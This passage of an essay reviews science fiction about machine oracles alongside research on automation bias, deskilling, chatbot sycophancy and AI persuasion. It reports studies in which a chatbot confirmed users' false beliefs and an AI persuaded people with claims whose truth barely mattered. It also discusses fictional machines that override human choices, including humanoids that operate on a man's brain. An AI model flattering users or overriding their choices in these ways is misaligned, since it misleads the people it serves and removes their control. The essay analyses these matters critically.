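Suppose the loss would be only 100 at first, because people still remember how to manage by themselves. The expected loss is then 1 a year, and they are 9 a year better off with the machine. If their skills fade and the loss grows by 10 per cent a year, it will be 100 × 1.1ᵗ after *t* years. The machine is still just worth having after 24 years, when the loss would be 985, but not after 25, when it would be 1,083. After 40 years the loss would be about 4,500, which makes the expected loss 45 a year, against a benefit of 10.

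Nothing happens in the twenty-fifth year to warn them. The machine works as well as ever, and there is a 78 per cent chance that it has never failed. Switching it off would cause the same loss as a breakdown. The government can accept a loss of 1,083 at once, or keep the machine and be less than 1 worse off on average that year. A government that looks only one year ahead will keep it, and the following year the loss will be larger.

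Regular practice would prevent this. If practice costs 1 a year and holds the loss at 100, people are 8 better off every year. For the first seven years this looks like waste, since a society that doesn't bother does slightly better. From the eighth year onward it does worse. (Real skills need not fade at a steady rate, and researchers have since measured some real losses.)

### Forster's Mending Apparatus

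Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) described all three routes long before anyone built an electronic computer. Its people live alone in identical underground rooms. Buttons bring them food, music and baths, and they talk to thousands of friends through a screen. When they have any difficulty, they consult the Book of the Machine to find out which button to press.

Forster's story leaves unclear who makes the decisions. Franklin writes that the Machine makes them all, but a Central Committee still announces them. Forster says the Committee's members no more cause the changes they announce than kings once caused wars. They give way to pressures whose origin nobody knows, so there may be nobody in charge, human or mechanical.

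The people have grown feeble, partly because the authorities kill any baby who looks likely to be strong. When a passenger drops his Book on the way to an airship, he feels his arm muscles instead of picking it up, and the others walk over it. People are also losing the knowledge of how to repair the Machine, but this is harder to notice because each worker would pass a test of his own duties. The engineers who understood the whole Machine died long ago. They left full directions, but each of their successors has mastered only a part. As workers get to know their own duties better, they understand less of their neighbours' duties, so they serve the Machine with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence".

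Kuno, the son of a lecturer named Vashti, wants to see the surface of the Earth. He exercises by holding a pillow at arm's length until he is strong enough to climb an old ventilation shaft. He gets out without a permit, and the Mending Apparatus, which looks to him like a mass of long white worms, drags him back. In the years that follow, the authorities abolish the respirators that people need to breathe the outside air. Hardly anyone objects to losing this fallback, because hardly anyone used it. Even the lecturers who complain at first find they can put together a lecture on the sea from earlier ones.

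Then the music develops gasping sighs. Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus and threatens to go to the Central Committee, but learns that such complaints have to pass through the same committee she is already dealing with. It refuses to tell her whether anyone else has complained, so she can't find out how widespread the faults are. In time she hears the sighs as part of the tune, and other people get used to mouldy fruit and stinking bathwater.

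One night the beds fail to appear anywhere in the world. The Committee admits that the Mending Apparatus needs repair, and this calms everybody. A famous lecturer argues that the Apparatus has treated them so well in the past that they should wait patiently for it to recover. He is treating it like a sick friend, but past service is no reason to expect a broken machine to mend itself. Somebody eventually asks the inhabitants of Sumatra to learn how the central power station in France works, but by then it is far too late.

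All communication stops without warning. The silence alone kills thousands of people, who have heard the Machine's hum since birth. Vashti's door still opens because it hangs on a simple hinge, not connected to the power station. She crawls out among the dying and finds Kuno. He tells her he has met the Homeless, people living on the surface whom her society believed it had sent to their deaths. She expects some fool to start the Machine again, but he says humanity has learnt its lesson. A crashing airship then destroys the city and kills them both.

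People had good reason to rely on the Machine while it worked and somebody could repair it. They lost that reason when the last person who understood the whole Machine died, but none of them noticed because the music was still perfect.

### A machine that leaves for humanity's good

Forster's Machine breaks down, but the one in John W. Campbell's "The Machine" works perfectly and leaves on purpose. Campbell published the story in *Astounding* in February 1935 under the name Don A. Stuart. The blogger mporcius (2021), who read it in the original magazine, gives a full account of the plot.

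The Machine has run the Earth since the 1950s, and by the early twenty-second century most people lounge about or play games. A few have taken up old skills as hobbies. Tal Mason has built a 1940s aeroplane and refined the fuel for it, although the Machine forbids him to fly anything so dangerous. One day the air cars and food dispensers stop all over the world, and the Machine announces its departure. It explains that people on a distant planet built it and ordered it to improve their lives. After many generations of its help they had become ignorant and worshipped it as a god, so it left them. Now it sees the same thing happening on Earth. It reassures people that the race will survive even if many die, and that the hobbyists know how to grow food.

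Without food or heat for the first time in their lives, most people turn to savagery and cannibalism. Mason and a self-educated minority escape to an abandoned northern city, where they repair old equipment and fight off raiders. But within a few generations their descendants drift south, where they can pick food off the trees. They lose the habit of work and begin to worship the memory of the Machine, which they call "Gaht".

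The Machine leaves because it wants people to recover, and it is right that they have become dangerously helpless. But its departure causes the disaster that makes dependence dangerous. It also had less excuse than Forster's committees, because it had already seen one people decline in its care. It could have closed the food dispensers one district at a time while the hobbyists taught everyone else to farm. Instead it provided complete service for about a century and a half, then withdrew it all at once. Like Susan Calvin, it cares more about the species than about its individual members.

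The ending also counts against the Machine's diagnosis. Mason's descendants had no machine to look after them, and they still gave up work as soon as food was easy to get. In the first sequel, "The Invaders", set three thousand years later, the Earth is a garden where nobody worries, and aliens arrive and enslave everyone. If comfort makes people helpless, removing one source of it will not help for long. The remedy in Campbell's sequels is selective breeding, as if people had inherited their helplessness. But helplessness need not be inherited. A skill can vanish in a single generation if nobody teaches it, and children with the same ancestors can learn it again from anyone who remembers it.

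Critics disagree about how new the idea was in 1935. mporcius reports that the writer Lester del Rey thought it went against readers' expectations, since they all wished for machines that would make life easy. Franklin calls stories of overdependence quite commonplace by the 1930s, but the three he names there from that decade are all by Campbell.

### Safe from everything

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", published in the July 1947 issue of Astounding Science Fiction, concerns robots that do things for people instead of answering questions. A great brain on the planet Wing IV controls them, and they follow a Prime Directive, "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". Underhill sells clumsy household androids in the small town of Two Rivers. The day after he first sees the humanoids, he finds one waiting in his office, and he throws it out when it asks him to sign over his property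 in exchange for its service.

By that evening, Underhill's refusal hardly matters. One of his salesmen has quit because the man's own new humanoid tells him he need not work. The bank will lend Underhill nothing more, since the humanoids have made a very large deposit and he cannot compete with them. The owners of the trucking company have already signed. A humanoid serves him at the drugstore. Another stops his car when he drives through a red light and tells him that driving is much too dangerous for human beings. Underhill still does not trust the humanoids, but he has become dependent on them because his neighbours' decisions have changed the institutions he needs.

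Schlock Value (2021), reviewing *"With Folded Hands" by Jack Williamson*, points out that the robots are extremely helpful, not evil or bent on destroying humanity. The trouble comes from the Directive, which counts harm but gives no weight to what people gain by taking risks. A parent might let a child ride a bicycle because a happy afternoon is worth a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury, but a guardian who counts only the injury has to forbid the ride, however small the risk. Nothing people do is perfectly safe, so the same reasoning forbids nearly everything. Kirkus Reviews, in its notice of the later novel *The Humanoids*, describes the result as a ban on anything dangerous, exciting or new. The Directive's promise of obedience also becomes worthless, because most orders worth giving involve some risk.

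Asimov's First Law has a similar flaw, since a robot that strictly followed the clause about inaction would never let anyone climb a ladder. In *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, William Stoddard uses Williamson's story to show how science fiction writers comment on one another's earlier work in a kind of dialogue.

The evening before the humanoid comes to his office, Underhill whistles as he mends a sagging screen door with a hammer and nails. Soon he cannot open his own doors without a humanoid's help. His daughter, who had hoped to be a musician, gives up because the humanoids play better than she ever will.

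Underhill's lodger, a sick old man named Sledge, invented the humanoids after a terrible war, to stop people from killing one another. The two men build a weapon to destroy the brain on Wing IV, but it fails. The humanoids then operate on Sledge's brain, and he wakes up cheerful, believing he only imagined inventing them. Underhill quickly assures the humanoid beside him that he is perfectly happy too. It drives him home, and he sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

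People in Forster's world lost the desire to choose over generations, while surgeons remove Sledge's in one operation. He is content afterwards, but as with Bossy's patients, this doesn't show that he is better off without what he lost.

Underhill's family loses something every day that the humanoids work exactly as their inventor intended. The break-even calculation leaves out this loss because it assumes a benefit of 10. By that calculation, using the humanoids would be justified. Their brain never dies or forgets, so the chance of failure may be close to zero, and then the size of the loss from a failure would not matter.

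### Nine times seven

In Asimov's "The Feeling of Power", published in *If* in February 1958, people have forgotten how to do arithmetic without a computer. Earth is at war with Deneb, and computers guide the weapons on both sides. Myron Aub, a low-grade technician, studies ancient computers for amusement. They date from a time when people still designed computers, and from them he works out how to multiply with pencil and paper. His superiors refuse to believe it until he shows them.

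Aub hopes his discovery will help humanity. The generals see that men are cheaper and easier to replace than computers, and that the new science of "graphitics" lets them put a human crew aboard a missile instead of a computer. Aub kills himself. At his funeral Shuman, the programmer who first recognised the value of his work, reflects that nine times seven is sixty-three and that he needs no machine to tell him so.

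A civilisation that had forgotten its multiplication tables seems unlikely to be able to fight an interstellar war, and Asimov presumably exaggerated for the sake of the joke. But he does explain the forgetting by having computers design other computers for so long that nobody needs to know how they work. The Machines of "The Evitable Conflict" became impossible to check for the same reason.

Aub's method of recovery is more believable. He can study old machines that use the lost methods and check his sums at once on new ones. The people of Sumatra had to study their power station while it was failing, but Aub could make his mistakes while the computers still worked. A society that wants to recover a skill should do so before the machines that replaced it fail.

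Regaining a skill also does not guarantee that people will use it well. Aub makes his society less dependent on computers, and the first result is that soldiers can steer missiles that only computers could steer before. This makes the missiles cheaper, but the soldiers have to ride in them and die.

### What people safely depend on

A defender of the machine could reply that everybody depends on something. If farming stopped tomorrow, most of the world's people would starve, but if nobody had ever invented it, a much smaller population would be living by hunting and gathering. Humanity is therefore dependent on farming by the definition used here, and few people regret it. Medicine has allowed many people to grow up who could not now manage without doctors. Plato tells of an Egyptian king who objected that writing would make people forgetful. The king was probably right, but hardly anyone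 would give up books to be able to recite epics from memory.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks dependence is bad in itself, but a machine oracle differs from farming in important ways. Suppose there are 1,000 farms, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, about ten fail in a typical year, and the other 990 can feed those families. A single machine with the same chance of failing lasts a century on average, but when it fails, everyone loses its help at once. The average loss is the same, but a society can easily survive a few farm failures each year and may not survive the failure of the machine. Farming loses this advantage when it becomes uniform, as in Ireland in the 1840s, where so many people relied on one kind of potato that a single disease caused a famine.

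Farmers can also teach other farmers, and a doctor who dies leaves colleagues with the same knowledge, but nobody could rebuild a computer that other computers designed.

The difference in judgement is probably the most serious. A farmer who cannot manage without his plough can still tell when the harvest is poor and decide to buy a different plough. People ask a machine oracle what has gone wrong and what to do instead. If they lose the ability to answer these questions themselves, they can no longer notice that the machine has got worse. Vashti could still hear the gasping sighs in the music, at least for a while, but the flaws in a bad economic plan are harder to notice.

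Some of these dangers come from how people use the computers, which they could change. They could compare answers from several independently designed computers, or settle every tenth question without a computer to stay in practice, but nobody in these stories does either.

### Whether they wanted to be free

Asimov returned to the subject late, in a story that *The New York Times* commissioned for its magazine of 5 January 1975. In *The Life and Times of Multivac* (reprinted in Creative Computing, 1976), only five million people are left. Robots look after them and tend the parkland they live in. Multivac has become a worldwide network with nearly a million outlets. It lets people say whatever they like, because talk makes no difference, and prevents or punishes only acts.

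A small Congress of people meets to talk about freedom. A man named Hines has actually attacked one of Multivac's outlets, and the mathematician Ron Bakst has given evidence against him. Bakst's friends are disgusted, and one of them, Noreen, tells him that Multivac will protect him from physical harm but will not make anyone speak to him.

Bakst has betrayed Hines to win Multivac's good will and get a private interview. For more than ten years he has treated Multivac's network as a mathematical game, and he wonders how to prove that any such network must contain at least one point whose disconnection would be decisive. If he means that losing one point must always cut a network in two, he is wrong. In a ring of six computers, each linked to its two neighbours, any one can fail and the other five can still exchange messages. Multivac redesigns itself continually, so if it had looked for a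 weak point, it could presumably have removed it.

He gets the interview, gains Multivac's confidence and disables it permanently. When he tells the members of the Congress, they stare at him in silence. He reminds them sharply that they have talked of freedom and now have it. Then, less certainly, he asks whether that isn't what they want, and the story ends before anyone replies.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction reads the story as a satire on the many revolts against ruling machines, in which Asimov questions whether such a revolt is desirable or necessary. That fits his long-standing sympathy for government by machine. But the silence can mean at least two things. The members may never have wanted to govern themselves and have enjoyed complaining because it was safe, in which case they have lost the wish to choose. Or they may want to govern themselves and have just realised that they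 don't know how to grow food or run a hospital. They would then have lost only the skills and institutions, which they could rebuild given enough time.

Bakst doesn't know which it is, and he has decided for five million people without asking them. He could hardly have held a vote, since everyone on Earth was always near one of Multivac's outlets. The Congress would have learned more from a month without Multivac than from all its meetings, but Multivac would have prevented such a trial, and after what Bakst has done, no one can switch it back on.

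## What later studies found about reliance on automated advice

Psychologists have studied reliance on automated advice since the 1990s, often by giving people deliberately wrong advice and counting how many follow it. Nobody in the stories runs such a test. A hospital can also take a computer away from its doctors and see how they manage, whereas Multivac would never have let the Congress try a month without it.

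Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine didn't report it, and errors of commission, in which they follow its wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. Algorithm aversion means rejecting good advice because it came from a machine. Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight because it came from a machine, which may be sensible or foolish depending on the machine.

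Calibrated trust rises and falls with the adviser's reliability. Suppose a program correctly diagnoses 95 per cent of broken arms and 60 per cent of lung diseases. A doctor who accepts 80 per cent of its answers on each has roughly the right amount of trust overall, but trusts it too little about arms and too much about lungs.

### An aid that was almost always right

Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley set out much of the vocabulary in their review "Humans and Automation" (1997). They called overreliance misuse, and the neglect of useful automation disuse. False alarms are a common cause of disuse. If a fault occurs in one hour out of 10,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also goes off by mistake in 1 per cent of the other hours, the staff will hear about 100 false alarms for each true one, and might understandably disconnect it. Parasuraman and Riley drew on accidents and earlier research,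 so they could show that misuse and disuse both happen, but not how often.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested misuse directly in "Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?" (1999). Students watched gauges in a simulated flight task, some with the help of a monitoring computer that was highly but not perfectly reliable. Students with the computer missed roughly four in ten of the events it failed to report, while students without it missed very few. When the computer recommended a wrong action, most of the students followed the recommendation, even though the gauges contradicted it and they had been trained to believe the gauges.

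The experiment shows that people can stop checking good evidence because a machine is monitoring it for them. Gulliman is in much the same position in "All the Troubles of the World" when Othman leaves the worst crime off the day's list. The experiment doesn't show that pilots would be safer without automation, because students in a laboratory don't expect to crash, and those without the computer were already so accurate that it could hardly have helped them.

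Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, quote a 2016 review which found that people made more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An adviser that is nearly always right gives people very little practice at catching its mistakes, and a machine oracle would give them hardly any.

### Rejecting a forecaster that makes mistakes

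Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey studied the opposite mistake in "Algorithm Aversion" (2015). In some of their experiments, people used information from business students' applications to forecast how well the students would do, and a statistical model made the same forecasts. Some participants first saw the model's forecasts, including its errors. Everyone then chose whether to earn a bonus from the model's later forecasts or from a person's. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human forecaster.

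One explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect, so a single error by a machine disappoints them more than a person's would. If so, advertising a machine as infallible is a poor way to win lasting trust, because people will lose more confidence in it after its first public mistake than the mistake warrants. Mandleco seems to fear this when he hushes up ECAIAC's explosion. However, the experiments involved small bonuses and forecasts that nobody could get exactly right, and people may behave differently when they could lose their jobs over a wrong choice.

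Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found what looks like the reverse in "Algorithm Appreciation" (2019). They asked people for an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then gave them advice and let them revise it. To measure the influence of the advice, they used

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 160 pounds, is told 180 and settles on 170 has moved halfway toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. Participants gave the same advice more weight when the researchers attributed it to an algorithm than when they attributed it to other people. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgement. National security professionals gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

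A person can appreciate algorithms in this sense and still rely on them too little. Someone who gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.4 and other people's advice a weight of 0.3 prefers the algorithm. But if its estimates are as good as his own, and it makes different errors, he would do better to give it 0.5.

The two sets of results are compatible, because Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm fail and Dietvorst's had. People may think well of a machine at first and then give up on it too quickly, much as the town in "The Old Man in the Cave" gives up on its adviser.

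### Friend or enemy

Both accepting wrong automated advice and rejecting correct advice have led to deaths in war. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The operators' established practice was to accept the automated settings. In 1988, the combat system of the American warship *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

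Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; final version 2024). Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the adviser had finished "extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

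People who knew little about AI changed their answers after receiving its advice about 20 per cent of the time. Those with a moderate background in AI did so 25 per cent of the time, and those with the most background 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that they learn its limits as they learn more about it.

This is plausible, but the curve shows how often people changed their answers, not how often they were wrong to do so. Half of the advice was correct, and changing a wrong answer to a right one is good judgement. The upper end of the scale also contains few real experts, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

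It would often have been reasonable to follow the advice. In the practice rounds, people got 53 per cent right, barely better than chance. Suppose such a person believes that a well-tested AI is right 90 per cent of the time. When they disagree, the probability that the AI is right and the person wrong is 0.9 × 0.47 = 0.423, and the probability of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.53 = 0.053. The person should then expect the AI to be right in 0.423/(0.423 + 0.053), or about 89 per cent, of their disagreements. Nobody had told the participants that the AI was in fact right only half the time.

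In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. They estimated that in the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the matter, the cadets followed the AI's wrong advice about 8 per cent of the time and the survey group about 18 per cent. These estimates allow for differences such as age and practice scores.

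The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for an untested one, while the young members of the public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of calibrated trust. It shows that the cadets paid attention to how the adviser was described, which would usually be a good habit, but in this experiment both advisers were wrong equally often, so the description had nothing to do with accuracy.

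The study credits military education only tentatively, because people were not randomly assigned to West Point. The cadets had also scored 77 per cent during practice, against 52 per cent for the public, and they took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably much too high. They say they selected only rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer. But the 702 members of the public did five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so only about 1,560 of their easier rounds involved one. The analysis includes 1,592, so it seems to count rounds in which the AI and the participant agreed. Somebody who identified an aircraft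 correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as having rejected its advice.

### Doctors with wrong advice, and with good advice

Medicine offers better evidence about trained professionals. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis task with 223 health professionals. Correct advice from an AI greatly improved their decisions. The review reports that it made a right decision ten times as probable, but this must refer to odds, since a doctor who is already right half the time can't become ten times as likely to be right. Wrong advice made the participants significantly less accurate than they had been with no advice. Other work the review cites finds that junior staff and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when an answer is hard to check.

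People also seem to rely too much on chatbots built on large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce fluent answers). *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used such a chatbot showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong.

Machine explanations, which might help a doctor spot a bad reason, have had disappointing results so far. According to the review of medical education, they don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. A fluent explanation can make a mistake more convincing. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study of radiology, still calls the effect of different kinds of explanation unclear. Kahn and colleagues cite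 a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs make people check the answer for themselves, but this takes time, which people often use the machine to save.

Doctors also make poor use of good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with a language model scored a median of 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 per cent for those with only the usual resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

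This may be algorithm aversion, but the physicians may also have asked the model poor questions or struggled to tell its good answers from its bad ones. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later trial of the same model, GPT-4, found a modest improvement. It adds that doctors may benefit more if they have had training in AI.

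*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, tested whether specialists were simply adopting a chatbot's assessments. The researchers tried to tell which notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's help, and did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying. But if doctors accepted a wrong assessment for one patient in fifty, the overall pattern of their notes would hardly change, and that patient might still come to harm.

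### Whether doctors lose their skill

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, so they could not show whether people lose a skill by leaving it to a machine. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for growths that may become cancer. An AI can mark anything suspicious in the picture. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a common type of growth.

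*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues published it in 2025, using records from four Polish centres. They compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. The share of examinations in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648).

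A loss of this size could matter a great deal to patients. But the patients who came in the later months may have differed from the earlier ones, and nobody chose at random which doctors would use AI, so a change in the doctors' skill may not explain the whole fall. The size of the fall is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

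A Norwegian trial came to a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, which is almost a direct test of whether they had become dependent on it.

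The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth at least 5 millimetres across. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI and was 36.3 per cent after they lost it. The difference between the first and last phases almost disappeared when the researchers allowed for which doctors had done the examinations, because those who did most of them in the last phase had found more growths than the others from the start. The six experienced doctors went from 28.3 per cent to 26.7 with AI and 27.2 afterwards, changes too small to distinguish from chance. Of the 13 doctors, six got worse between the first phase and the last, five got better and two stayed about the same.

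The trial found no deskilling, though it could have missed a moderate amount. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes any result between a fall to about 23 per cent and a rise to about 31 per cent. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14.

The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they examined others without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may pay less attention while they are used to having help, and become attentive again once they know it is gone. Earlier research had found that doctors' eyes move less over the image when the AI is on. Such a habit would be much easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year Japanese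 study in which detection without AI did not decline, though the doctors may simply have improved with practice over that time.

AI might even help beginners to learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI did better afterwards on measures of quality, but the study included only six doctors.

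### Chatbots that agree with their users

A doctor who uses AI in a colonoscopy wants help with a definite task, but many people now bring chatbots their personal troubles, as everyone in Asimov's story does with Multivac. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when they do. Most of the evidence came from about 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude during one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

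Another version of Claude read the conversations, so that no researcher had to see them, and rated three risks in each as none, mild, moderate or severe. The risks were that the user might come to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement, or hand over an important personal decision or action. Asking for help with a computer program would normally count as none. Asking the chatbot to write every message to a girlfriend, and sending them unchanged, could count as severe.

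Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false belief, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations daily. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle included a moderate or severe case of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software.

These figures measure the risk of harm rather than actual harm. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some people sent messages Claude had drafted and came back to say things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". The real numbers are probably higher, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

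The chatbot usually agreed with false beliefs people already held, such as that the government was spying on them, and seldom invented new ones. People then built on each confirmation. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree instead of being accurate. This failing hardly appears in the stories, because their computers are supposed to be too cold to flatter anyone.

Users gave the moderate and severe cases a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. Conversations in which people had taken up a false belief also rated above average, while those that ended in a regretted action rated below it. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more candid answer. People who have come to believe something false don't know it is false, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to whether the advice was good.

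Developers use people's ratings to train chatbots. They build a preference model, a program that predicts which answer people would prefer, and reward the chatbot for answers that score well. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model on 360 invented conversations designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over. They generated up to 32 answers to each and picked the one that scored best. This didn't change the share of bad answers much, so in this test the preference model wasn't pushing the chatbot toward flattery or doing much to prevent it.

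Some users said they could not make a decision or get through the day without the chatbot. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user had apparently lost or rejected the support of friends and family. The chatbot may have drawn these users away from other people, or they may have turned to it because they were already alone. Finding out which would require a study that followed the same people over time.

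The ratings are also rough. Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95 per cent were within one level of human judgements, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A program that rated everything mild would be more than one level off only for the severe cases. In an older set of user feedback, the share of worrying conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why, since the people who gave feedback may have changed as well as the chatbot.

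### When the machine argues its case

People may follow an adviser they are free to refuse if it argues well enough. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026 and since revised) compared AI with people who are unusually good at persuasion. In the first three of its four experiments, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with an AI or a person who tried to change their minds, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

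The AI moved people about 13 points further than the control conversation did. Members of the public managed about 5 points and professional fundraisers 7. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition managed 8, although they had chosen the topics and prepared in advance. After another eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them, they reached almost 10.

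The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it wrote. It produced 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of such claims predicted persuasion very well, and it hardly mattered whether they were true. Participants could barely tell which partners had told them more falsehoods.

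The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a machine, so none of this is automation bias, and the AI won without a reputation for being logical or infallible. A warning might not have protected participants if they found the arguments convincing, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive.

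In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

In September 2026 the researchers questioned 2,782 people from the first three experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on them had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision about donating to charity. One conversation with a stranger therefore does little to make a lasting change in people's politics, but the effect might not fade in someone who talks to a chatbot every day, which nobody has tested yet. The participants had also signed up for paid surveys, and a good speaker might do better in person than by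 typing.

### From one person to a society

The evidence is strongest for one person doing one task with a known answer. Under those conditions, people do follow wrong advice they could have checked, and they also ignore good advice. It is hard to predict from this how a whole society would behave, because much depends on how its members check one another.

The rate at which individuals accept wrong advice does not determine how often a society will accept it. Suppose three officials must approve a computer's plan in turn, and each accepts a wrong plan 18 per cent of the time, like the young members of the public in the aircraft task. If each checks the plan independently, the chance that a wrong plan gets past all three is 0.18 × 0.18 × 0.18, or about 0.6 per cent. If the second and third sign whatever the first has approved, the chance is 18 per cent. If their superiors punish anyone who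 refuses, it could be much higher.

Experiments of this kind also need a known right answer. The researchers knew which aircraft belonged to the enemy, so they could count how many people wrongly trusted the AI. Nobody could run that test on the choice between farms and cities that Susan Calvin was content to leave to the Machines.

Sharma and colleagues suggest one way small individual effects might add up. If people working with AI outcompete people working alone, and their work reflects their own values a little less, then more and more of the economy and culture could drift away from what people want. The hypothesis is reasonable, but their data can't test it, because they studied separate conversations and could not see what anyone did at work the next day or whether competitors did the same.

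The Norwegian trial is also hard to compare with the fiction because it lasted less than four years, and every doctor in it had done at least 100 colonoscopies beforehand. In "The Feeling of Power", nobody alive has ever learned the skill that the computers took over. The Norwegian doctors also went back to working without AI in clinics that still had experienced colleagues and everything else they needed. No hospital has yet trained all its doctors with AI for thirty years, but one that had might do much worse in the same trial.

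## Whether the stories anticipated the present debate on AI

In *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), Jonathan Swift describes a professor who wants to write books by machine. Forty pupils turn iron handles on a wooden frame, which rearranges blocks with words on them, and he boasts that it will let the most ignorant person write philosophy or law. Falk (2020), in *Artificial Stupidity*, calls him a pioneer of what is now language modelling. It would be easy to say that Swift anticipated the chatbot, but "anticipated" can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence:

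- Prediction: he foresaw that such machines would exist. He must have made a claim definite enough to be wrong, and his failed claims have to count too.
- Influence: people who later built such machines, or argued about them, took something from him. They must have known his work, at least at second hand, and acted differently because of it.
- Early statement of a problem: he saw a difficulty that such machines would raise. The reasoning itself has to be in the book, and not just a familiar-looking machine.

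Swift was mocking the scholars of his day, hardly making a prediction, and engineers did not need him to give them the idea. But he saw that a machine could produce scholarly-looking text for someone who had learned nothing, which is a problem many teachers now have. A story about a machine oracle can likewise be worth reading for the problem it raises, even if it fails as a prediction.

### The wrong kind of computer

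Most of the stories were poor predictions. Their typical computer is a single state-run machine, exact and cold. In 2026 many companies sell competing AI systems to anyone with a phone. The systems make mistakes that their users notice, and often flatter people.

These differences change the reasons for trusting a machine. People who doubt one chatbot can ask another, but the characters in the Multivac stories have no other machine to ask. A company profits when customers come back, so it has a motive to please them that the operators of a government computer would not have. Visible mistakes also make it hard to believe that a machine is infallible, although people in experiments still follow wrong advice.

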